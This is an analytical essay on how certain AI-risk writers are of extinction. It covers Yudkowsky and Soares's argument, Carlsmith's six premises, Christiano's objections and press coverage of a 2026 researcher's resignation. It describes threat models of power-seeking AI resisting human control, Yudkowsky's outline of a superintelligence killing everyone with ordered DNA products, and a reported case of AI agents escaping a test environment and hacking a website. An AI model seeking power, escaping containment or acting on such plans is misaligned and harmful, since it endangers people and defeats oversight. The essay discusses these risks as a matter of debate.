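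The second step is that such a system would have a reason to displace humans. Yudkowsky assumes his readers know why, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains the reasoning. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable system that makes plans would tend to seek power and resist anyone who tried to take it away. It would not need to hate anyone to do this. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI system would also be actively trying to spread.

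Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence would be able to kill everyone. In his standard example, it emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades or bribes someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound because he expects something much more intelligent than he is to think of a better plan.

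Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from the third step, that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again, and he thinks humanity would work out alignment this way within a hundred years if it had unlimited attempts. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but he expects some problems to appear only in systems already able to kill everyone, and nobody would be left to learn from that failure.

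He adds that one careful developer can't solve the problem by holding back. In 2022 he guessed that five more organisations would be able to destroy the world with AI within two years of the first. Somebody would therefore have to use an aligned system to stop all the others. His example of a large enough act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, though he says he doesn't advocate it. A system that could do that would itself be dangerous, so he sees no way to avoid having to align a dangerous one.

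### What the title means

The book's full claim has more conditions than its title. *Book Review*, a long discussion of the book on LessWrong, quotes the claim from page 7. It is that everyone will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The prediction would no longer apply if developers first discovered much better techniques or learned how their systems work inside.

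Yudkowsky and Soares had put these conditions on the claim before 2025, rather than adding them then to soften it. In his 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result was that everyone would die. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares began his answer with the same qualification about modern methods.

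Critics are right that Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain superintelligence would be fatal under the conditions they specify. *Book Review* agrees with most of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but would add "probably" before "dies". Yudkowsky and Soares left that word out, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance".

The book gives less attention to whether anyone will build superintelligence. According to a review in Lawfare, it focuses on what would happen if engineers succeeded. Someone who was sure both that superintelligence would be fatal and that companies would build it soon would be certain of doom, as the label suggests. Despite the "if" in the book's title, that description would fit Yudkowsky and Soares unless they think people might stop.

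### Whether people can stop

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that if the most powerful organisations all refrained from building AGI, they would only postpone the disaster, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He mentioned this exception without suggesting that anyone pursue it.

Two months earlier, on 1 April 2022, he had published a gloomier LessWrong post, usually known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers who took this as near-certainty of doom, with no conditions attached, understood him correctly.

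Yudkowsky still opposed resignation. He defined dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 earns about the same as raising it from 33 to 50 percent. On this definition, the most dignified action is whichever most improves humanity's chance of survival. He rejected the idea that dying with dignity meant accepting death and no longer trying to prevent it, because that would not improve the odds.

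The purpose was partly psychological. People who can work only if they expect to succeed may talk themselves into believing in a bad plan, and Yudkowsky wanted a goal that would keep them working without such illusions. He also thought that people who saw their situation clearly would be best placed to use any unexpected luck that made survival possible. But he admitted that he was taking some time off and trying less hard than before.

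The date made the post harder to interpret, as did the last few lines, in which Yudkowsky teased readers about whether it was an April Fool's joke. A colleague at MIRI replied, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the pessimism was sincere, that the title was a joke, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Many readers still disliked the message. One wrote that, emotionally, helping humanity to die with dignity was the same as giving up, but another said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* provisionally accepts both the pessimism and the aim of improving the odds, but calls the framing depressing. It recommends the attitude of a losing card player who plays for the few cards that could still win the game.

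Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares have acted as if they think governments might stop AI development. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research, which had been its main work for most of its history. The book's online resources include a draft treaty, and Soares argued for an international ban in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction with Nate Soares*. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, he and Yudkowsky write in the book that "the situation is not hopeless".

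They also think that giving a single P(doom) can do harm, and they call the practice "defeatist" in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website. If most pessimists think the world can prevent a catastrophe but won't, and everyone assumes they mean it can't, people may not try, and a preventable disaster could happen because everyone expected it.

This doesn't make them optimists. Yudkowsky could believe that a ban would work and still think it very unlikely that governments will agree to one. But he has moved from a post in spring 2022 that treated survival as unattainable to a book that asks readers to help achieve it, and a critic who quotes only the post leaves out that change.

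### Yampolskiy's nines

Roman Yampolskiy's estimates of the probability of doom range from 99.9 to 99.999999 percent, higher than any figure Yudkowsky accepts. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports the highest estimate and his remark that Elon Musk's much lower one was "a bit too conservative". Yampolskiy said people should abandon the technology now because advanced AI would be nearly impossible to control. He also said an uncontrolled superintelligence would be equally bad whoever built it.

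So many nines make more sense as a claim about permanent control than as a forecast about any particular system, which would be hard to justify. People would have to keep control of every superintelligence anyone ever built, including later and more capable ones, and one irreversible failure would be enough to cause catastrophe. People usually quote the figure without a derivation, so this is a reconstruction, but it fits his emphasis on control.

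Even a small risk becomes a near-certainty if it continues for long enough. Suppose the chance of losing control for good is 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through one year is then 99 percent, and the chance that control fails at some point in *n* years is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If humanity has a 1 percent chance of losing control to AI each year, the cumulative risk is about 63 percent over 100 years and 99 percent over 500. It passes 99.9 percent after roughly 690 years and 99.999999 percent after about 1,830. Someone can therefore consistently believe that next year will very probably be fine and that humanity is almost sure to lose control eventually.

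This defence has limits. Lists of P(doom) figures usually give Yampolskiy's as the risk over 100 years. To reach 99.9 percent in that time, the yearly risk would have to be about 7 percent, and to reach the highest figure it would have to be about 17 percent. The calculation also assumes that the risk never falls. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years as people learned to build safer systems, the total would never exceed about 14 percent. So Yampolskiy's figures depend on his belief that lasting control is impossible, and the arithmetic is not evidence for that belief.

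The figure is also hard to reconcile with his advice unless it is conditional. If abandoning AI would save humanity, and humanity's overall chance of survival is one in a hundred million, then the chance that people will abandon it is at most one in a hundred million. It would be odd to campaign for something so unlikely. He more plausibly means that doom is almost certain if people go ahead with AI, which is the same kind of claim as in Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

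### Christiano's objections

The best-informed criticism of this near-certainty comes from other people who are worried about AI. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 points of agreement with *AGI Ruin* and 27 of disagreement. Most people who held only the views in the agreements would be called doomers. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and he doesn't trust the world to respond sensibly. He also agrees with the advice behind "Death with Dignity", that people who think things look doomed should try to improve the log odds of success.

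He objects to each of the main steps in Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training because nobody was guiding it, whereas developers can deliberately shape an AI system. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. If humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have had those qualities, at least within the present range of human abilities. Breeding might still fail far beyond that range.

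Christiano also finds the story about microscopic machines unrealistic. In his view, it describes what might happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful system today. He expects developers to build many less capable systems first, which would already have either caused harm in more boring ways or transformed research, including alignment research. He also doesn't think systems could easily hide their abilities as they improve, since developers constantly train them to do impressive things.

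Christiano's most important objection is to Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try. He agrees that developers must get alignment right the first time it really matters, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems. He worries that nothing will force them to use what they learn, because they can make valuable products without solving alignment. That makes the danger largely a failure of institutions, and it is harder to be nearly certain about how institutions will behave than about a scientific impossibility.

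Overall, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky raises good considerations and then draws conclusions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He also points out that much of Yudkowsky's confidence is based on intuitions that Yudkowsky says experience has confirmed. If so, those intuitions should help Yudkowsky make better predictions than other people, and Christiano offered to compete with him on any question Yudkowsky chose.

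Christiano acknowledges that he states most of his disagreements without much argument. His post is therefore less useful as evidence against any particular step in Yudkowsky's picture than as evidence that an expert can accept much of it without being nearly certain of doom. Events have supported him on one point, his prediction that AI systems would contribute to research before they could overpower humanity. By the autumn of 2026 they were contributing to research in mathematics, though this has not made him less worried about the outcome.

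### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The "systems" in the table are AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would do for them.

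| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
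| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5 percent. He described this as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could also happen by a route that doesn't fit all six, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He treated the number as rough. With his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

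He still called the risk "disturbingly substantive" and thought that he and many of his readers might live to see humanity lose control for good. But he had two doubts about his own reasoning. He was describing one very specific way the future could go, and such visions are usually wrong. And most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already shared his concern.

Soares thought 5 percent was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he responded to a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. Carlsmith had given the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95, which multiply to 77 percent. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expected.

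Carlsmith and Soares disagreed much less about when dangerous AI will be possible than about what happens next. If it is possible by 2070, Carlsmith's figures imply about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and Soares's about 90 percent. Part of the difference comes from how suddenly they expect AI to become dangerous. Soares said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds, and he expects AI to cross a similar gap quickly. Carlsmith found that example fairly persuasive, but noted that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually.

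Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would make people more careful. Soares thought few AI systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so he considered such a disaster unlikely. If one did happen, he expected governments to fail to learn from it, as he thought they were failing to learn from COVID-19. Carlsmith thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the world would respond with research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. He cited the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents as a precedent.

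Soares expected alignment to be just hard enough that nobody would manage it between the arrival of the first sufficiently capable system and someone's reckless use of one. He didn't claim that it is uniquely difficult. His near-certainty depended heavily on how little time he thought there would be, and he told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

### The trouble with multiplying

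Soares also criticised the method, arguing that people tend to give each premise a probability near 50 percent because they like to look reasonably uncertain. With three premises, the result is about 12.5 percent, and with six, about 1.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it depended more on the number of premises than on the facts. He called this the multi-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to get through them all.

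The mistake, according to Soares, is to judge later stages without learning from the earlier ones. If Trump survives the first two stages, he is probably a better campaigner than the forecaster thought, so the remaining stages should look much easier. Similarly, if companies have already built dangerous systems and released them by mistake, people probably handle AI badly and are more likely to fail at the next stage too.

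A writer can also get a low probability for the opposite conclusion, that humanity survives. Soares imagined someone who thinks humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. If that person gives the three requirements probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them puts humanity's chance of survival at 22.5 percent. Soares used these numbers, which weren't his own estimates, to show that whichever outcome has to meet a list of requirements will look unlikely.

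Carlsmith had discussed this bias in his report, and accepted that the stages might be more closely connected than his numbers allowed. But he replied that some conclusions do require several things to happen. The chance of winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark is tiny, and multiplying probabilities is a valid way to calculate it. He thought the case for catastrophe had at least three separate parts: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail at it. He also doubted that survival required everything on Soares's list, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

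Soares is right that a low number is not reassuring just because someone reached it by multiplying. But his criticism does not show that the true number is high. He also multiplied to reach 77 percent, and his result was that high only because he was 95 percent sure of two contested premises. If the case has six necessary steps, a person who is 95 percent sure of the conclusion has to be about 99 percent sure, on average, of each step given those before it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence is that strong. Carlsmith examined the same steps at length, took all of them seriously and was far less sure of most of them.

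### Why one forecaster distrusts high estimates

A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum explaining his unease about estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was around 10 percent, and he thought 70 or 80 percent within a lifetime was probably wrong. He had met someone at a social event who said 96 percent.

He noticed that people around him treated Soares's reply as a reason to ignore calculations like Carlsmith's altogether. He thought they should give some weight to both possible explanations for the low answers, that the method is biased and that doom really does require several things to go wrong. He also distrusted long arguments that use imprecise concepts. Even if an AI system with unlimited intelligence would be extremely dangerous, that doesn't establish how dangerous the systems of the next few decades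 will be. He added that many of the early arguments were about imagined systems that don't much resemble present ones.

His strongest point is that a small group of intelligent people has spent years developing the case that AI will be catastrophic, and nobody has put comparable effort into the case against. People who think the idea is silly usually go and do something else. A newcomer will therefore find the worried side better prepared, just as someone who debates professional Christian apologists may lose every argument without having good reason to convert.

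This is a reason to lower a very high estimate somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much. It also applies to any unpopular theory that only its supporters have studied, including those that turn out to be true. The forecaster acknowledged that he was partly reacting to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held, and he worried that he had left himself unable to change his mind in response to other people's arguments about AI itself.

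## How a few voices came to represent everyone concerned

Critics often attribute the views of Yudkowsky and Soares to everyone concerned about AI risk, although most of these people are far less certain of doom. One likely reason is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote about the problem early and gave the field many of its terms. They also make short, absolute claims that are easy to repeat, and opponents gain by attacking the most extreme claim they can find. There is good evidence that all of this happens, but much less evidence of how far it has shaped public opinion.

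### The people who wrote first

Few people were writing about AI and extinction in the early 2000s, and they had to find their own terms. Yudkowsky coined "friendly AI" for a safe and benevolent system. By 2008 he was writing about "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to do so again. In 2014 Soares and a colleague at MIRI wrote a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. A 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors introduced "corrigibility", a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. "P(doom)" comes from LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded.

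Newcomers who look up the vocabulary of AI risk soon find Yudkowsky's essays, and may assume that everyone who uses his terms shares his forecast. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, is a counterexample. In September 2026 he wrote that the company had no plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence" and that he feared superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement". MIRI was already using nearly every technical word in those phrases a decade earlier. But Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 percent, which isn't a claim of near-certainty.

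The field's ideas also came from outside MIRI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay that rejects the extinction warnings, Ball singles out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking as earlier influences. The borrowed words are easy to trace, but it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that they lead readers to attribute Yudkowsky's confidence to the whole field.

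### Short claims and hedged ones

A flat prediction is easier to quote than a range with conditions. The day after *Time* published Yudkowsky's article in March 2023, a Fox News reporter read out its warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" at a White House press briefing and asked for a response. A reporter would be unlikely to read out Joe Carlsmith's six premises and the product of their probabilities. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states almost their whole argument, and people who never open the book can still repeat it.

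The reactions to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 give a rough idea of how much simplicity helps a post spread. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected posts from AI company employees who broadly agreed with him, with each post's view count after a day or two. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans!" and gave a single number, and his post had 40.2 million views. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, replied that he didn't know what probability he gave to literal extinction, but that he thought AI could go badly in several ways and humanity would need luck to avoid them all. His post had 506,000 views, about one-eightieth as many.

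Other differences between the two posts could explain much of that gap. Hubinger leads a team whose job is to prevent the outcome he described, and he posted three hours earlier than Wolfe, who was replying to him. The figures also count against one version of the theory, in which any mention of probability stops a warning from spreading. Hubinger's estimate of "over 10 percent" was apparently simple enough to spread, since his post drew many more views than the Coxon post he was answering, which had no number in it and drew 24.1 million.

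Journalists' choice of interviewees also matters. Two magazine articles from the second half of 2025 called their subjects doomers but described quite different moods. One of them, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) in *The Atlantic*, said its subjects were moving towards "a sort of fatalism". It quotes Soares as saying "We've run out of time" and Max Tegmark as saying that people were two years away from something they could lose control over. Both men are among the more pessimistic people concerned about AI risk.

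A few months later the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people for *MIT Technology Review*, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces the start of the article, most of them say they expect dangerous systems slightly later than they did a year before. "Thank God we have more time," the researcher Jeffrey Ladish told him. Lovely also writes that many of them would rather call themselves AI safety advocates than doomsayers.

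Some of the contrast may be due to growing talk of an AI bubble in the intervening months, but much of it probably comes from whom each writer asked. Two well-chosen examples can't show that the press as a whole favours the most extreme voices. That would require counting who gets quoted across a large number of articles.

### Opponents' choice of target

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the "weak man" in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. A weak man is a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people make, and that their opponents publicise because it is easy to defeat. It differs from a straw man, which is a terrible argument that nobody really makes. Alexander's example is an atheist who attacks religion by describing the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation known for picketing funerals. Because the church exists, believers can't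 complain that the atheist made it up.

Alexander thinks the tactic works by changing which members of a group come to mind first. People think of a sparrow as a typical bird and an ostrich as an odd one, but someone who grew up among ostriches and emus would find the sparrow strange. Similarly, someone who associates religion with the Dalai Lama will have a different opinion of it from someone who associates it with Torquemada. Adding the word "some" doesn't help much, since the reader still hears about the same few people. Alexander also believes that seeing a bad argument for an idea defeated makes people more inclined to doubt the idea later, even when they hear a better argument for it.

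He then argues that the group's moderate members defend extreme members they disagree with, because they expect to be judged together. The essay relies on recognisable examples and offers no data, and its account of how moderates respond fits the AI debate only loosely. Paul Christiano, for example, published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky when he could have kept them private.

Yudkowsky's argument is not weak either, and Christiano accepts much of it. It attracts critics because its conclusion is so strong. A critic needs only a plausible story in which humanity survives to cast doubt on a 95 percent estimate of disaster, but casting doubt on a 10 percent estimate takes much more work because it requires ruling out nearly every route to disaster.

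In August 2025 two White House advisers used the label to declare the whole concern refuted. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his argument that doomers had assumed one leading model would suddenly begin to improve itself and leave every competitor behind. Instead, Sacks said, several companies had models of similar quality and kept overtaking one another.

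Sacks added that freely available models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, so no single company could control the technology. He expected many specialised products to share the work. People still had to give the models context and check their output, and he rated the models' ability to set their own objectives "at zero". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, agreed and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

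Sacks attacked what was for years the best-known story of how AI would take over, in which a single system suddenly improves itself. But by 2020, most of the safety researchers in one survey thought that story less likely than they had when they entered the field. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he expected developers to build many weaker systems first. He could have agreed with nearly everything Sacks observed about the market in 2025 without lowering his estimate of the risk. Sacks also saw competition between companies as a protection, but Coxon, who had worked at two of those companies, thought it was the main reason they took risks.

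Krishnan's argument was about timing, but Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify having a lot of people work on the problem now. Krishnan's criticism applied more to Daniel Kokotajlo, who called the two advisers' posts "deranged and/or dishonest", because his *AI 2027* scenario, published that April, imagined AI becoming all-powerful by 2027. One disappointing product was weak evidence even about timing, and thirteen months later Hubinger wrote that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than people at Anthropic had expected.

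Critics outside government also treat a few voices as representative, sometimes knowingly. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI were badly wrong and sped up the development that doomers wanted to delay. He says he had planned to build an essay around an "absurd tweet" by Tegmark, which he concedes was "perhaps not representative of all doomers" but calls typical of what he had heard from many. He also quotes another critic, Casey Mock, who says that nearly all the forecasts of "the doomer community" have been wrong. It is fair to criticize Tegmark for his own tweet, but that tweet and the remarks Marcus heard don't establish what other people concerned about AI risk had predicted.

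Alexander saw that the complaint about weak men can go too far. If members of the Westboro church throw bricks through someone's window, the victim may say so without first praising other Christians. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks Yudkowsky's proposal of airstrikes on data centres is reckless should be free to criticise him for it, and he is influential enough to deserve the attention. But it is unfair for the critic to then use that proposal to dismiss someone who wants companies to publish their safety tests.

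### What people imagine about a rival group

Research on American politics suggests that people readily mistake a group's most distinctive members for its typical ones. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups associated with that party. On average, respondents thought that 32 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6 percent were, and that 38 percent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did.

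Ahler and Sood also ran an experiment in which they told some participants the true shares. Those participants then saw the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them. This supports part of Alexander's account, because it shows that beliefs about who belongs to a group affect how extreme the group seems.

For its report *The Perception Gap* (2019), the non-profit More in Common surveyed about 2,100 American adults in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. It asked for their own views on divisive subjects and for their guess at how many supporters of the other party held each view. Democrats and Republicans both thought that about 55 percent of their opponents held views the researchers classed as extreme, when the true figure was about 30 percent. The guesses of people who read the news most of the time were almost three times as far off as those of people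 who read it only now and then. Reading the news may not be the cause, since keen partisans may read more of it.

Both studies are about the two main US parties, which have tens of millions of supporters and a rivalry going back generations. People concerned about AI risk are a much smaller group, and most members of the public have probably never met one. Misperceptions of this group could be worse, because people know it only through the news, or milder, because fewer people feel hostile toward it. A survey could test this directly by asking the public to guess how many AI safety researchers put the chance of extinction above 90 percent, then comparing the guesses with the researchers' own answers. People can also make this kind of mistake without hostility. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, for example, overestimated how pessimistic his own colleagues in the field were.

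### One estimate in the news

The Coxon episode shows how one person's estimate reached the headlines. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to TechSpot (2026), he was at OpenAI from July 2023 until he moved to Anthropic in July 2026. He resigned on 8 September, accusing both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. An hour and twenty minutes later, Hubinger quoted one of his posts and said he was correct.

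Their statements sounded alike but differed in almost every detail.

| | Coxon | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | "the people building AI" | his own |
| Event | AI "could kill us all" | AI kills all humans |
| Probability | none given | over 10% |
| Period | by the end of the decade | within the next decade |
| Present models | not what scares him (on CNN, a day later) | risk is "low" |

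The periods are the easiest detail to confuse. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. Hubinger added a caveat after his main post, so it was easy to miss. He said that the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's latest risk report had also found, and that he was worried about a future superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the caveat in full.

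The headlines below are examples, not a representative sample of the coverage. Several outlets kept both the number and the period, including Fox Business, PinkNews in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. None of these three headlines mentioned that the risk from present models is low, but GDN Online and the radio station Gaydio gave the number, the period and that caveat within the first two sentences of their stories.

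Other outlets left the number, the time frame or both out of their headlines. *Shut It Down* (2026), from the South African site Briefly, kept the 10 percent but not the time frame, and described Hubinger as a former employee, though he still works at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had no number in its headline and said "this decade" in its first line, but gave Hubinger's actual figure and time frame further down. A Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) mentioned a warning of "human extinction" in the headline, with neither number nor date. On the same day, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reduced the two men's statements to the word "doomsday".

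Some writers combined the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attaches Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date and credits Coxon with both, although the article itself has the details right. Shendruk also attached Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date, which makes the danger sound more than twice as great.

Conversely, Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to Coxon. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, combines the two men's words in a single quotation.

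Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, is easier to defend because the date did come from Coxon. But he was describing what AI developers believe, and the headline presents it as his own claim. Another version of the headline has no date.

A few writers changed the strength or meaning of the estimate. In its explainer on how AI might kill people, Axios said researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, which would also be true of one chance in a billion. Newport quoted Hubinger accurately in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, but the title presented his warning as a threat. Windows Central had similarly changed an older estimate by Dario Amodei, retelling his 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" as a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all".

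None of these headlines said that AI will kill everyone. The writers nearly always kept either the probability or the word "could", so they made the warning vaguer without making it certain. But a reader who sees "could kill all humans" with no number has to guess how likely the researcher thinks it is, and the word "doomsday" makes a high guess more likely. Most of the mistakes were in the headlines of accurate articles, so people who read further could correct them.

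Coxon himself also let a few people speak for everybody, as opponents do. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as if they all agreed, though in the same series of posts he said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, also wrote about what "AI developers believe" without saying how many of them do.

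The episode also suggests that fame doesn't always go to the people most certain of doom. For a few weeks the best-known voices on AI risk were Coxon, who gave no probability, and Hubinger, whose estimate starts at 10 percent. When a BBC presenter asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, he called it "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

Forlini suggests several reasons why Coxon's post spread further than earlier warnings. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. Many Americans were already uneasy about data centres and jobs. She also mentions Coxon's confident tone and how quickly Hubinger backed him. Coxon's posts drew over 150 million views within two days, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

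Ball suggests that the posts may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing. He complains that the coverage hardly examined where the claims came from, because most people assumed that those who build the technology knew best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who regretted "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about two months. He and Hubinger were also unrepresentative because both came from the same company.

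Politicians responded to the warning without establishing what it was. Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. In Washington, a growing number of lawmakers asked for new rules, while Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

### The suspicion of marketing

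Many people thought the warnings were advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The theory is that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that strict regulation would hurt smaller rivals more than the market leaders. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing". But she couldn't see why anyone would want to say such things, and said she would plead with investors to stay away from a company with those values.

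Coxon had expected the charge and wrote in his resignation posts, "This is not a marketing stunt." He gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, so he had nothing to gain from the sale. Drake Thomas, who still works there, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still feel that way once the sale had raised billions. Axios reporters sided with the employees because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private over several months.

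Coxon's shares are good evidence of his sincerity, but they are no evidence of the companies' motives, because a company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe. Hubinger's post still fits the theory poorly, since he told prospective investors that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem. The theory also doesn't explain Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

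In Ball's subtler version, the industry spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that the men came to believe it. Their warnings would then be sincere but mistaken. That may be right, but it concerns whether the danger is real and has little to do with how sure concerned people are of doom. If the cruder theory were right and the industry's employees were exaggerating for effect, their real estimates would be lower than their public ones and even further from certainty.

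Other critics accepted that Coxon was sincere but objected that he had revealed nothing. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and said that general warnings without evidence of specific negligence would lead to bad policy. Forlini partly agreed, because Coxon hadn't named a project to stop or a law to pass, but thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak.

### The pressure to sound moderate

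Some people with alarming estimates have no reason to announce them. Coxon complained that frightened executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Neither named anyone, but some public statements fit the description. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there were plausible scenarios in which AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. His audience could not tell whether he had in mind a probability far below 1 percent or one close to Hubinger's.

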